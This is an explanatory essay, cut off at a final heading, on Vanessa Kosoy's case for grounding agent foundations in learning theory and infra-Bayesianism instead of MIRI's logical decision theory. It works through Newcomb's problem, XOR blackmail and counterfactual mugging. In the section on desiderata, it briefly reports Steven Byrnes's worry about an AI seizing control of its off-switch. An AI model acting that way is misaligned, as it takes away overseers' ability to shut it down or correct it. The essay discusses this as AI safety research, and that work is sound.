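# Vanessa Kosoy's case for learning theory over logical decision theory in agent foundations

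## What MIRI's decision theory and logical induction were for, and what learning theory measures

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what intelligent agents are and how they should reason and choose. Its practical motive is artificial intelligence, since predicting how a very capable AI system will behave before it exists requires some account of what it means to form beliefs and act on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, shaped the field in the 2010s and approached it largely through decision theory and the study of uncertainty about logic. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher whose work MIRI has supported, would instead build the field on learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how well an agent can do when it starts out ignorant of its environment. In an August 2019 comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision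 theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy called MIRI's approach to decision theory "confused", arguing that nobody can study deciding apart from learning.

### What MIRI wanted from decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its designers, because the system will find strategies that nobody thought to test. The designers also need to know exactly what problem the system is solving. Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess as their model. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches backwards through the tree of possible moves. The full tree is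 far too big to build, but without the concept nobody could explain why a chess program's shortcuts ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligence in general.

The obvious way to make a good choice is to list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the best. Decision theory is needed because this method doesn't explain how to work out what would happen after actions the agent won't take. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it took another means asking about a situation that contradicts its code. The problem gets worse when the program plays against a copy of itself. Neither copy can physically affect the other, yet they must act alike, so it makes no sense to imagine one changing its move while the other's stays the same. It is also unclear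 what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that matches the agent only 98% of the time.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, and shows how badly a simple agent can go wrong. The agent knows its own source code and must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. If there were a proof of "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", the agent would find it and take the 5, which would make the statement true. The first half would hold because the agent gets $5, and the second because in logic anything follows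 from a false premise. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the agent, given enough time to search, finds the proof and takes the $5.

Nobody at MIRI expected a real AI system to fail in quite this way. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained in *Comment on decision theory* that the aim was never to make AI systems follow a particular decision theory. He described counterfactuals and coordination as "holes or anomalies in our current best understanding" of good reasoning, and compared the work to discovering probability theory before trying to build a probabilistic reasoner. Trial and error might produce such a reasoner anyway, as evolution did, but its builders would be working without understanding the principles behind it.

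Bensinger also quotes Nate Soares on how the two halves of the programme fit together. Soares considers the function that maps an AI's next action to how good the universe turns out to be. Finding an action that leads to a good outcome is a problem of logical uncertainty, because nobody can simply compute the function. Decision theory defines the function by specifying what "if the AI takes that action" means.

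This claim is modest, so the objection that no working AI system contains a decision theory of this kind does not undermine the programme. But the claim doesn't specify how to tell whether a confusion has been cleared up. In practice, researchers judged decision theories by the choices they prescribed in a small set of puzzles.

### Three theories and three puzzles

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats each possible action as evidence about the world and takes the one with the highest expected payoff given that evidence. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) compares what each action would cause, holding fixed everything the action does not physically affect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third rule, FDT. The agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given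 that anything else that computes or accurately predicts the function will arrive at the same output. FDT belongs to the family of logical decision theories, which also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT).

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An EDT agent takes one box, because one-boxers can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxers only $11,000. A CDT agent reasons that the $1,000,000 is either already there or not, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. It takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent takes one box, because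 the prediction depends on the same function as its choice.

XOR blackmail is a problem in which EDT does worse than CDT and FDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The letter arrives. An EDT agent pays, because among people who get the letter, those who pay have no termites. But paying does not affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of infestation is p, an agent disposed to pay loses p × $1,000,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, while an agent disposed to refuse loses only p × $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

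In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. CDT and EDT agents that see tails keep their money, because they have nothing to gain by paying. An agent choosing a policy before the toss would decide to pay, because paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100) and refusing has an expected value of zero. An FDT agent pays even after seeing tails, at least in the version its inventors prefer, where the agent chooses a whole policy rather than a single act. Such an agent is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

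Demski and Garrabrant make paying up look less perverse by giving an equivalent game in which it resembles ordinary discretion. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by reporting his honest belief, and he is good at guessing how Alice thinks. If Alice draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she is the sort of person who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. She loses 50 cents a game on average if she always shows low cards, and 25 cents if she never does. The better policy therefore requires her to hide a low card even though showing it would save her money in that game.

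Philosophers have disputed FDT's verdicts. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who can see a bomb in the left-hand of two boxes and can escape it by paying $100 for the right-hand one. A predictor planted the bomb because it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. Under FDT, the agent should take the left-hand box and burn. Yudkowsky and Soares judge decisions by average winnings over many repetitions, and the advice is sound by that standard because agents who follow it almost never find a bomb. However, that average may not matter to an agent who can already see one.

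The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a different complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and it matters more to the argument over learning theory. He says the theory gives no method for working out what would follow if a function had a different output from the one it actually has. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this. Their formula takes as input a graph of which facts depend on which functions, and they say that learning such a graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem. In each of the puzzles above, the agent is given the graph.

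### Logical induction

An agent that reasons about the outputs of computations it has not run needs degrees of belief about them, but ordinary probability theory allows only 0 and 1. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in a conclusion as in whatever implies it. A perfect Bayesian is therefore certain of every digit of π. Real reasoners lack this certainty, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that nearly all the reasoning of a very capable AI would involve this kind of uncertainty, since working out what a plan will lead to is also a computation.

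*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaces perfect consistency with a test that a limited reasoner can pass. It treats each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share. A slow theorem-prover publishes one result after another. A trader is any strategy whose daily orders a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited, across all the ways of settling the sentences that the published theorems leave open. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits the market.

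This criterion forces the reasoner to learn. Take the sentences "the nth digit of π is a 7" for larger and larger n, and suppose that no quick method predicts these digits. If the market kept pricing them at 30 cents, a trader could sell a few shares, wait for the theorem-prover to settle them, and then sell more, never risking more than it could afford to lose. It would have to pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, so it would make an average of about 20 cents a share forever. The criterion forbids this, so the price must move towards 10 cents. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor learns any pattern in the theorems that an efficient trader could bet on, often long before the proofs arrive, and that its beliefs about its own beliefs become accurate.

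Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It pools the efficient traders into a single firm, with a budget for each, and every day searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. A computer could run the algorithm in principle, but its inventors describe it as "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm only assigns probabilities, so an agent would still need a decision theory to choose actions.

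### Regret and realizability

The logical induction criterion sets a reasoner against a large class of rivals and demands that none of them profit without limit at its expense. Learning theory judges agents in much the same spirit, with reward in place of trading profit. Let μ be an environment, π the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action given everything it has seen) and T the number of rounds. Write V(π, μ, T) for the total reward that the policy earns on average in that environment, and V*(μ, T) for what the best policy for that environment would earn. Then:

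Regret(π, μ, T) = V*(μ, T) − V(π, μ, T)

The standard illustration is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose one lever pays $1 on 60% of pulls and the other on 40%, and the player does not know which is which. Over 1,000 pulls, a player who knew the better lever would expect to win $600. A player who pulls at random expects $500, a regret of $100, and the regret keeps growing by 10 cents a pull for as long as the game lasts. Always pulling the left lever gives a regret of zero if it is the better one and $200 if it is the worse. Another player tries each lever 50 times and then sticks with whichever has paid more. The trial costs $10 on average, and there is about a 2% chance of settling on the wrong lever, which would cost $180 over the remaining 900 pulls. The expected regret is roughly $14, whichever lever is better.

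Learning theorists focus on the last clause. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below a stated limit in every environment of a given class, so an agent can't satisfy it just by guessing right in one of them. If the bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round approaches zero, and the agent has in effect learned which environment it is in. For two-armed bandits like this one, good algorithms keep regret to roughly the logarithm of the number of pulls. Some classes have no useful bound. If one of the levers permanently destroys the machine and the player can't tell which, every policy has high regret in at least one of the two cases. Theorists have to exclude such traps or find a way around them.

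Many guarantees for Bayesian agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Even without this assumption, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, an agent that mixes many hypotheses will never predict much worse than any one of them. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the agent's total prediction error, measured in bits, will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 10, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Almost all other guarantees can fail without realizability. For example, an agent might have only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40%, when the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds never settle. The agent will become nearly certain of one false hypothesis,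 then of the other, and will keep switching between them forever.

The situation is even worse for choosing actions. The best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant point out that all existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume realizability. AIXI satisfies this assumption for computable environments only by being uncomputable itself, and so bigger than anything it has to learn about.

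A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it. An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, including its world-model, and that self-model would already be as large as the whole agent. This would leave no room for the rest of the world or for the rival hypotheses that Bayesian learning has to weigh. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might have the right hypothesis in a sense, by storing the true laws of physics and the starting conditions in compact form, but be unable to compute what it implies. Such an agent is logically uncertain and cannot test the hypothesis against what it sees. Kosoy and her collaborator Alex Appel devised infra-Bayesianism for agents that lack the true hypothesis.

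The decision puzzles have the same difficulty. The predictor in Newcomb's problem contains an accurate model of the agent, so an environment that includes the predictor is at least as complicated as the agent that has to learn about it. Updatelessness requires even more of the agent, because it can follow the policy it would have chosen at the start only if it could already conceive of every situation it would later meet.

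## Kosoy's argument that learning and deciding cannot be studied apart

In all of the decision puzzles, the agent already knows how the predictor works, and Kosoy asks how it could have found out. She begins her August 2019 comment on Finnveden's post by attributing to both MIRI and academic philosophers the assumption that learning a model of the world and choosing an action given a model are separate problems. Anyone who accepts this can set the learning aside, assume that the model has a particular shape, such as a network of causes and effects, and argue about the best rule for choosing. Kosoy thinks the two problems are inseparable, because a type of world model "is only meaningful if it comes with an algorithm" for learning models of that type.

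In Newcomb's problem, an agent's model might contain an arrow from its choice to the contents of the opaque box. The agent has only a record of what it did and what it then saw, and in that record the money appears when it takes one box. A philosopher would still call the arrow a mistake, because the predictor filled the box before the agent chose. Whether the arrow belongs in the model depends on which patterns in the record count as grounds for drawing one. Until someone settles that, CDT's rule of taking the action with the best effects doesn't determine which action to take. EDT has a similar gap, since it requires the probability of each outcome given actions that the agent may never have tried. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT leaves open how an agent would learn the graph.

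If Kosoy is right, some of the disputes between these theories have no answer as they stand. Two people can agree about everything an algorithm will do and still disagree about which theory it follows, as happened in the thread. Kosoy had remarked that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, looks like CDT. Finnveden replied that reinforcement learning without a model of the world learns EDT's policy in most or all situations. Kosoy explained that she meant how such an agent's model treats actions. Observations depend on earlier actions, but nothing in the model causes the actions, which the agent sets freely. CDT treats choices the same way. Both labels are defensible, and choosing between them wouldn't help predict what the agent will do.

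The argument doesn't require agents to learn everything by trial and error. When Kosoy published a research agenda in 2018, a critic objected that people have avoided nuclear war by thinking, and that nobody could have learned to avoid it by experiment. She answered that by "learning" she meant only that the agent doesn't know the true environment at the start. An agent that works out the effects of a bomb from physics fits this description, because it first had to acquire its knowledge of physics.

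### Newcomb's problem, repeated

Learning normally takes a sequence of experiences, so Kosoy has the agent play Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Suppose it keeps a running average of what each choice has paid. One-boxing pays far more on average, so after a few tries of each the agent will settle on one box. It chooses as CDT recommends, by taking the action that its model links to the best effects. But those links come from experience and differ from physical causation, since the agent has come to believe that taking one box makes the money appear.

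Kosoy had already made this point about AIXI in 2018, and it had some experimental support. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested basic reinforcement learning agents on a version of Newcomb's problem in which a robot chooses whether to carry out a repair. The agents learned to take the action with the highest expected utility, without changes to the standard algorithms.

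However, her claim that *any* reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing was too strong. It holds when the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice on each round. But suppose the agent chooses at random, with a 90% chance of one-boxing, and the predictor knows this probability but can't foresee the choice. The predictor then fills the opaque box on 90% of rounds, independently of what the agent chooses on each one. One-boxing therefore pays $900,000 on average, and two-boxing pays $901,000. An agent that compares these averages will start to two-box more often, and the predictor will respond by filling the box less often. Two-boxing will still look $1,000 better, so the agent will keep shifting towards it, and its earnings will fall towards $1,000 a round.

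*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for value-based agents, which estimate how much each action is worth and favour the actions with the highest estimates. Such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are still the best available once the environment has responded to the policy. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable in the random-draw version, because the box would then be full and taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. Environments that respond to an agent's policy also occur outside philosophy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and users who adapt to a recommendation system.

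Kosoy had seen part of the difficulty in 2019. Later in the same thread, she noted that a perfect predictor needs either an agent that doesn't randomize or access to the agent's random bits. She wrote that if the predictor responds only to the agent's probabilities, the agent will find it hard to discover this from experience. She thought a hypothesis could capture this behaviour but would be complex and hard to learn. The exception therefore weakens her claim that ordinary learning algorithms already solve Newcomb's problem. It doesn't show that learning and deciding can be studied separately, since what the agent chooses still depends on how it learns and what the predictor lets it observe.

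A defender of the original puzzle could object that Newcomb's agent plays only once. Kosoy replies by asking how the agent knows that the predictor will be right the first time. Perhaps it has met many other predictors, but then it has already had its sequence of experiences and learned from them that one-boxing brings the money. She does assume that the agent is patient. When she says that an agent converges to some behaviour, she means that it comes closer to that behaviour as it gives more and more weight to the future. An agent that cares only about the next few rounds has no time to learn anything, and she finds such agents uninteresting.

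### XOR blackmail, repeated

Newcomb's problem is a case where EDT does better than CDT. Kosoy wanted to show that a learning agent could also handle a case where CDT does better, and chose XOR blackmail. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even if she already knows she will pay. Their CDT agent refuses because his causal graph puts the termites upstream of his decision, so nothing he does can affect them. Kosoy's agent has to refuse without being given the graph.

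In each round, a letter arrives or doesn't, the agent pays or doesn't, and the agent then finds out whether the house has termites. Suppose termites appear in 1% of rounds and cost $1,000,000, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. An agent that always refuses gets a letter only when there are termites. It loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 a round on average. An agent that always pays gets a letter only when there are no termites, which is in 99% of rounds. It loses the same $10,000 to termites and another 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 to the blackmailer, for a total of $10,990.

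The ordinary theory of reinforcement learning guarantees little here, because the predictor makes the environment too complex for the agent to model in full. Kosoy's solution is to give the agent incomplete models, which are hypotheses that constrain some features of the environment and leave the rest open. She considers two of them:

- **Φ1:** Termites appear with probability *p*, whatever happens with the letters and payments.
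- **Φ2:** If the agent pays, there will be no termites.

Φ1 is true as long as it refers to the overall rate of infestation. (It can't refer to the rate after a letter has come, since a refuser who gets a letter certainly has termites.) Φ1 doesn't specify when letters will arrive, but this doesn't matter to an agent that ignores them. If termites cost *c*, refusing guarantees an average payoff of −*pc*, or −$10,000 with these numbers.

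Φ2 looks more dangerous because an agent that believed it might be expected to pay forever. It is false about physical causes, but the agent will never see anything that contradicts it, since there are in fact no termites whenever the agent pays. The agent avoids paying forever because Φ2 also leaves open when letters will arrive. If none ever came, the agent would have no chance to pay and could get termites every time. Φ2 therefore guarantees only −*c*, or −$1,000,000 a round, which is far worse than what Φ1 offers.

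Kosoy's agent seeks a guaranteed average payoff. If Φ1 is among its hypotheses and the hypotheses are learnable, its average payoff must eventually be at least −$10,000. If it kept paying, its average would be −$10,990, so it has to learn to refuse. It can do so without disproving Φ2 or working out what physically causes what.

A more specific version of Φ2 would tempt the agent more. An agent that has been refusing will have noticed that letters come on only 1% of rounds and that termites never appear without one. If it adds these facts to Φ2, it will conclude that paying would cut its losses to 1% of $1,000, or $10 a round. It might well try paying, but letters will then arrive on 99% of rounds, which refutes the new hypothesis. The agent loses money on this experiment, and regret bounds are meant to limit such losses.

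This example supports Kosoy's case better than Newcomb's problem does, because here the standard theory of learning fails and her extension gives a definite answer. But her comment only sketches the reasoning, which depends on whether agents can learn from incomplete models in general. She also conceded that the method fails on counterfactual mugging unless the agent can commit in advance. The only problems she said she was "genuinely unsure how to deal with" were those of superrationality, where agents are supposed to cooperate simply because they reason alike. She saw little evidence that MIRI's approach had succeeded there either.

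### Leong's objection

Chris Leong, another commenter on Finnveden's post, objected that people can model learning and deciding as separate without assuming that they really are. For example, calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but someone can use it to find the volume of a sphere without believing this about space, because the formula only has to work as an approximation. Kosoy didn't reply to this objection.

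Leong is right that separating learning from deciding is not wrong in itself, and Kosoy does it herself. Many of her proofs use an algorithm called posterior sampling, in which the agent picks a model at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and then follows the best policy for that model for a while. The second step is purely a decision problem, because the model has already been chosen. She can separate the steps this way because the regret bound applies to the whole algorithm, so it covers any errors the separation introduces.

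The decision theories have no such bound, and in the disputed cases the approximation is poor. Treating a steel ball as continuous barely changes its calculated volume. In Newcomb's problem, replacing the physical graph with the one an agent would learn from experience changes the answer from taking two boxes to taking one. Leong's point is therefore a reason not to call the whole approach confused, as Kosoy did, but it doesn't show that anyone can settle the puzzles without considering learning.

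### Desiderata before algorithms

Kosoy instead begins with desiderata, which are precisely stated properties that a good agent should satisfy, whatever algorithm it runs. Hers are usually regret bounds. She states a desideratum first and then looks for an algorithm that satisfies it, mainly to prove that the property is achievable. In her 2018 agenda, she wrote that she was quite willing to throw such algorithms away afterwards.

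The agenda defines intelligence as the ability to make choices that effectively promote one's goals in an environment one doesn't fully know. The argument of the 2019 comment follows from this definition. If intelligence involves acting without full knowledge of the environment, a theory of choice for agents that have this knowledge covers only part of intelligence. In 2018 Kosoy expected most of decision theory to be "solved (or dissolved)" once agents could learn about environments as complex as themselves and modify their own code.

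Stating a desideratum can be informative even when it turns out to be impossible. In a 2023 update to the agenda, Kosoy considered the natural-looking demand that an agent learn quickly in any environment that has a short description and always lets the agent get back to where it started. She refuted this with a game in which the agent has to guess a password of, say, 20 binary digits. It gets a reward only if every digit is right, and otherwise it starts again. The password takes 20 bits to describe, but there are more than a million possibilities, and no agent can avoid trying about half of them on average. A theory of intelligence therefore has to ask for something weaker or find a reason to exclude such environments.

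The 2023 update starts from AIXI because it combines learning and planning with a preference for simple hypotheses, which Kosoy thinks any sophisticated model of the world requires. She then lists AIXI's problems as a model of real agents: it is uncomputable, it has no guarantee of doing well in any particular environment, and it can only value what it observes directly. In 2018 she had counted the paradoxes of decision theory among AIXI's apparent flaws, but the 2023 list of key problems has no separate entry for them.

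People often asked her what some item on the list had to do with making AI safe. She answered that every basic question about agency matters. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency that researchers don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, dangerous AI systems. If it has that aspect, its designers don't know why or how, and they will probably fail at the precise task of giving it the right goals. This argument is rather too sweeping, since it would make every open question about agency equally urgent, and an AI could be useful without being able to protect humanity on its own.

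In 2021, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared Kosoy's method, which starts from desiderata, with the more common one of starting from an algorithm, such as a neural network or a model of the brain, and looking for ways it could go wrong. He thought the two would lead to very different proofs, though the difference had at first seemed small to him, since any good property proved of an algorithm can be called a desideratum, and people who start with desiderata will have some algorithms in mind. Someone who starts from algorithms worries directly about an AI seizing control of its off-switch. A proof on Kosoy's approach might never mention off-switches, because seizing one would lead to a bad score and the regret bound rules out bad scores.

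Byrnes thought this seemed too easy. He suspected that an AI able to invent new concepts would have to pursue goals in its own thinking, and that nobody could prove a regret bound for such an AI without first dealing with the dangers the bound was supposed to rule out. Kosoy replied that any genuine reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that goes to zero in the limit, relative to some natural prior. She believed this was true of deep learning too, although nobody yet knew how to describe the right prior. Even if she is right, researchers may not find the proof in time to use it, and it may be less simple than her current ones.

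### What Kosoy took from logical induction

Kosoy criticized MIRI's decision theory, but not all of its work. In *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, Kosoy (2017) argued that the principles behind logical induction apply far beyond logic. A trader in Garrabrant's market can profit by betting that one in ten digits of π is a 7, even if it makes no other predictions. Its strategy works like an incomplete model, and traders could use the same kind of strategy to bet on things other than mathematical sentences, such as the weather.

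She developed the idea into a forecasting method. A sequence of bits might have a 0 in every even-numbered position and no pattern the forecaster could ever learn in the others. A Bayesian whose hypotheses all describe the complete sequence may have no true hypothesis, and so is not guaranteed to notice the zeros. Kosoy's forecaster can have a hypothesis about the even-numbered bits alone. If the true source of the data satisfies any incomplete model on the forecaster's list, the forecasts will converge to agreement with that model. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced the result, described it as building on logical inductors to create a "purely learning-theoretic" formalism, with uses unrelated to logic.

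In 2019 Kosoy told Demski that logical induction had helped move her from strict Bayesianism towards incomplete models, but that she didn't think logic was the important part. She was also no longer sure how much the forecasting method itself mattered. An agent that has to act can choose the policy with the best guaranteed reward without forecasting first, as her agent does when it is blackmailed.

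## Infra-Bayesianism as the proposed replacement

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's attempt to generalize the way her blackmailed agent learned from incomplete models. It builds on imprecise probability, an older idea that represents a belief by a set of probability distributions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People usually offer less for a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red than for the same bet on the known urn, and they do the same when the bet is on black. No single probability explains this, because the prices for red and black would then have to add up to $100 for each urn. But someone who thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, and who values each bet by its worst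 case, will pay $50 for either bet on the known urn and only $40 for either bet on the unknown one.

### How an infra-Bayesian agent chooses

An infra-Bayesian agent treats its whole future in this way. A policy π and an environment together determine a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and observations. A hypothesis, which *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls a law, is a map Λ from each policy π to a set Λ(π) of such distributions. The set must be closed (it includes its own limits) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). Including the mixtures doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because a mixture is never worse than the worst distribution in it.

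Let U be the reward from one episode, and write E_P[U] for its average under the distribution P. The value of a hypothesis is the most that an agent who knew it could guarantee:

V(Λ) = max_π min_{P ∈ Λ(π)} E_P[U]

An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true gives each one a prior weight ζ(Λ), as a Bayesian would, and picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of worst cases:

max_π Σ_Λ ζ(Λ) · min_{P ∈ Λ(π)} E_P[U]

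If every set has only one member, this is ordinary Bayesian decision-making. Regret also carries over. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define it over T episodes as

Regret(π, Λ, T) = T · V(Λ) − min_μ E[total reward of π in μ]

where μ ranges over all environments consistent with Λ, including those that react to what the agent did in earlier episodes. This is a weaker standard than the usual one. The agent competes with what it could have guaranteed by knowing Λ, and not with the best policy for the environment it is actually in. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker standard partly because the usual one can be hopeless. In some families of problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

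### Is the agent too pessimistic?

Kosoy argues that an agent that prepares for the worst can still act, because some of its hypotheses are narrow enough to bound the risk, and it can learn that they are true. If its only hypothesis allowed every possible environment, it would have to assume that crossing the road is always fatal.

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion without relying on any assumption about its driver. The driver may brake or floor the accelerator, but the car's acceleration is limited. An agent that has learned this limit can cross in front of a distant car even if it assumes the worst possible driver. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses will earn, on average, at least roughly what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

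This answers the objection that the agent is pessimistic about everything, but the agent may still earn less than it could. Suppose a lever always pays 80 cents, and the agent's most favourable true hypothesis is that it pays at least 70. The agent has no regret by this definition if it earns 70 cents a round from another lever.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't model the predictor in detail, so its hypothesis contains two environments. In one, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box because it expected the agent to take only that box. In the other, the predictor left the opaque box empty because it expected the agent to take both. An agent that applies the worst-case rule directly takes both boxes, because that guarantees $1,000 and taking only the opaque box guarantees nothing.

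Kosoy and Appel avoid this with what they call the Nirvana trick. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction built into an environment, the agent receives an infinite reward. An agent that looks only at the worst case will never count on this reward, so the wrong predictions drop out of the calculation:

| Policy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
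| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One critic asked why anyone should use infinite rewards when they could just cross out the impossible cases. On this view, the trick only produces what its user already assumed. Its technical purpose is to let the hypothesis consist of ordinary environments that don't depend on the agent's policy, even though the predictor's behaviour does. Kosoy replied in 2023 that newer versions of the framework don't need the trick, and that the real test is whether a learning agent converges to the best reward in repeated Newcomb-like games generally, not only in the original problem.

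### Counterfactual mugging without precommitment

In 2019 Kosoy said that her approach failed on counterfactual mugging unless the agent could commit in advance. In March 2021, on the AI safety podcast AXRP, she counted counterfactual mugging among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves.

In the earlier version, the predictor asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads if it expects the agent to pay on tails. If the agent's policy is to pay and the predictor expected this, the policy is worth $4,950 on average. If the predictor expected a refusal, the agent has a 50% chance of contradicting the prediction when the coin lands tails, so the average reward is infinite. The worst case for paying is therefore $4,950. By the same reasoning, the worst case for refusing is zero, so the agent chooses to pay.

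The agent must still want to pay after it has seen tails. adamShimi (2021) explains in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* that the obvious way to update, conditioning each distribution separately on what happened, loses information. Here the agent would compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and would refuse to pay. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead keeps two extra numbers for each environment, the probability of what has happened so far (here 1/2) and the average reward from the branches that didn't happen. If the predictor expected payment, the heads branch contributes $5,000, and paying now subtracts half of $100. The total is again $4,950, compared with zero for refusing. The agent pays without any outside commitment because its updated beliefs still include what it stood to win on heads.

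### Transparent Newcomb and pseudocausality

On AXRP, Kosoy first said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves all these paradoxes, then narrowed this to "a very large class" of them. One exception is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the large box full.

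An agent that would leave the $1,000 on seeing the large box full ought to get the million. But if the predictor wrongly expects it to take both, the large box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Because it never sees a full box, it never contradicts the prediction and never receives the infinite reward. In the worst case, leaving the $1,000 when the box is full therefore earns only $1,000, the same as taking both, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy.

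Adding a little noise fixes this problem. Suppose the predictor does the opposite of what its rule requires 1% of the time. If it wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent now has a 1% chance of seeing a full box and contradicting the prediction. A 1% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the worst case is again a correct prediction. Leaving the $1,000 when the box is full then yields $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

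The original game fails because it violates pseudocausality, the condition that what an agent would do in a situation that never arises cannot affect its payoff. Transparency alone doesn't cause the failure, since no noise is necessary if the predictor fills the box only when it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the box *empty*. In that version, if the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent sees an empty box and its choice immediately contradicts the prediction.

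Kosoy argued in 2023 that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in problems that lack pseudocausality. Success would require an agent to keep following a hypothesis after seeing something that the hypothesis rules out, but a learning agent has to discard that hypothesis and act on its remaining ones. Her critic expected more of learning agents, and she replied that an impossibility theorem could probably be found.

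She later corrected part of this, saying that agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism, her extension of the framework, would leave the $1,000 in a repeated version of the full-box game, though they would depart from UDT in more complicated cases. The correction makes pseudocausality look more like a limit of the standard theory than a limit on learning in general.

### The theorems

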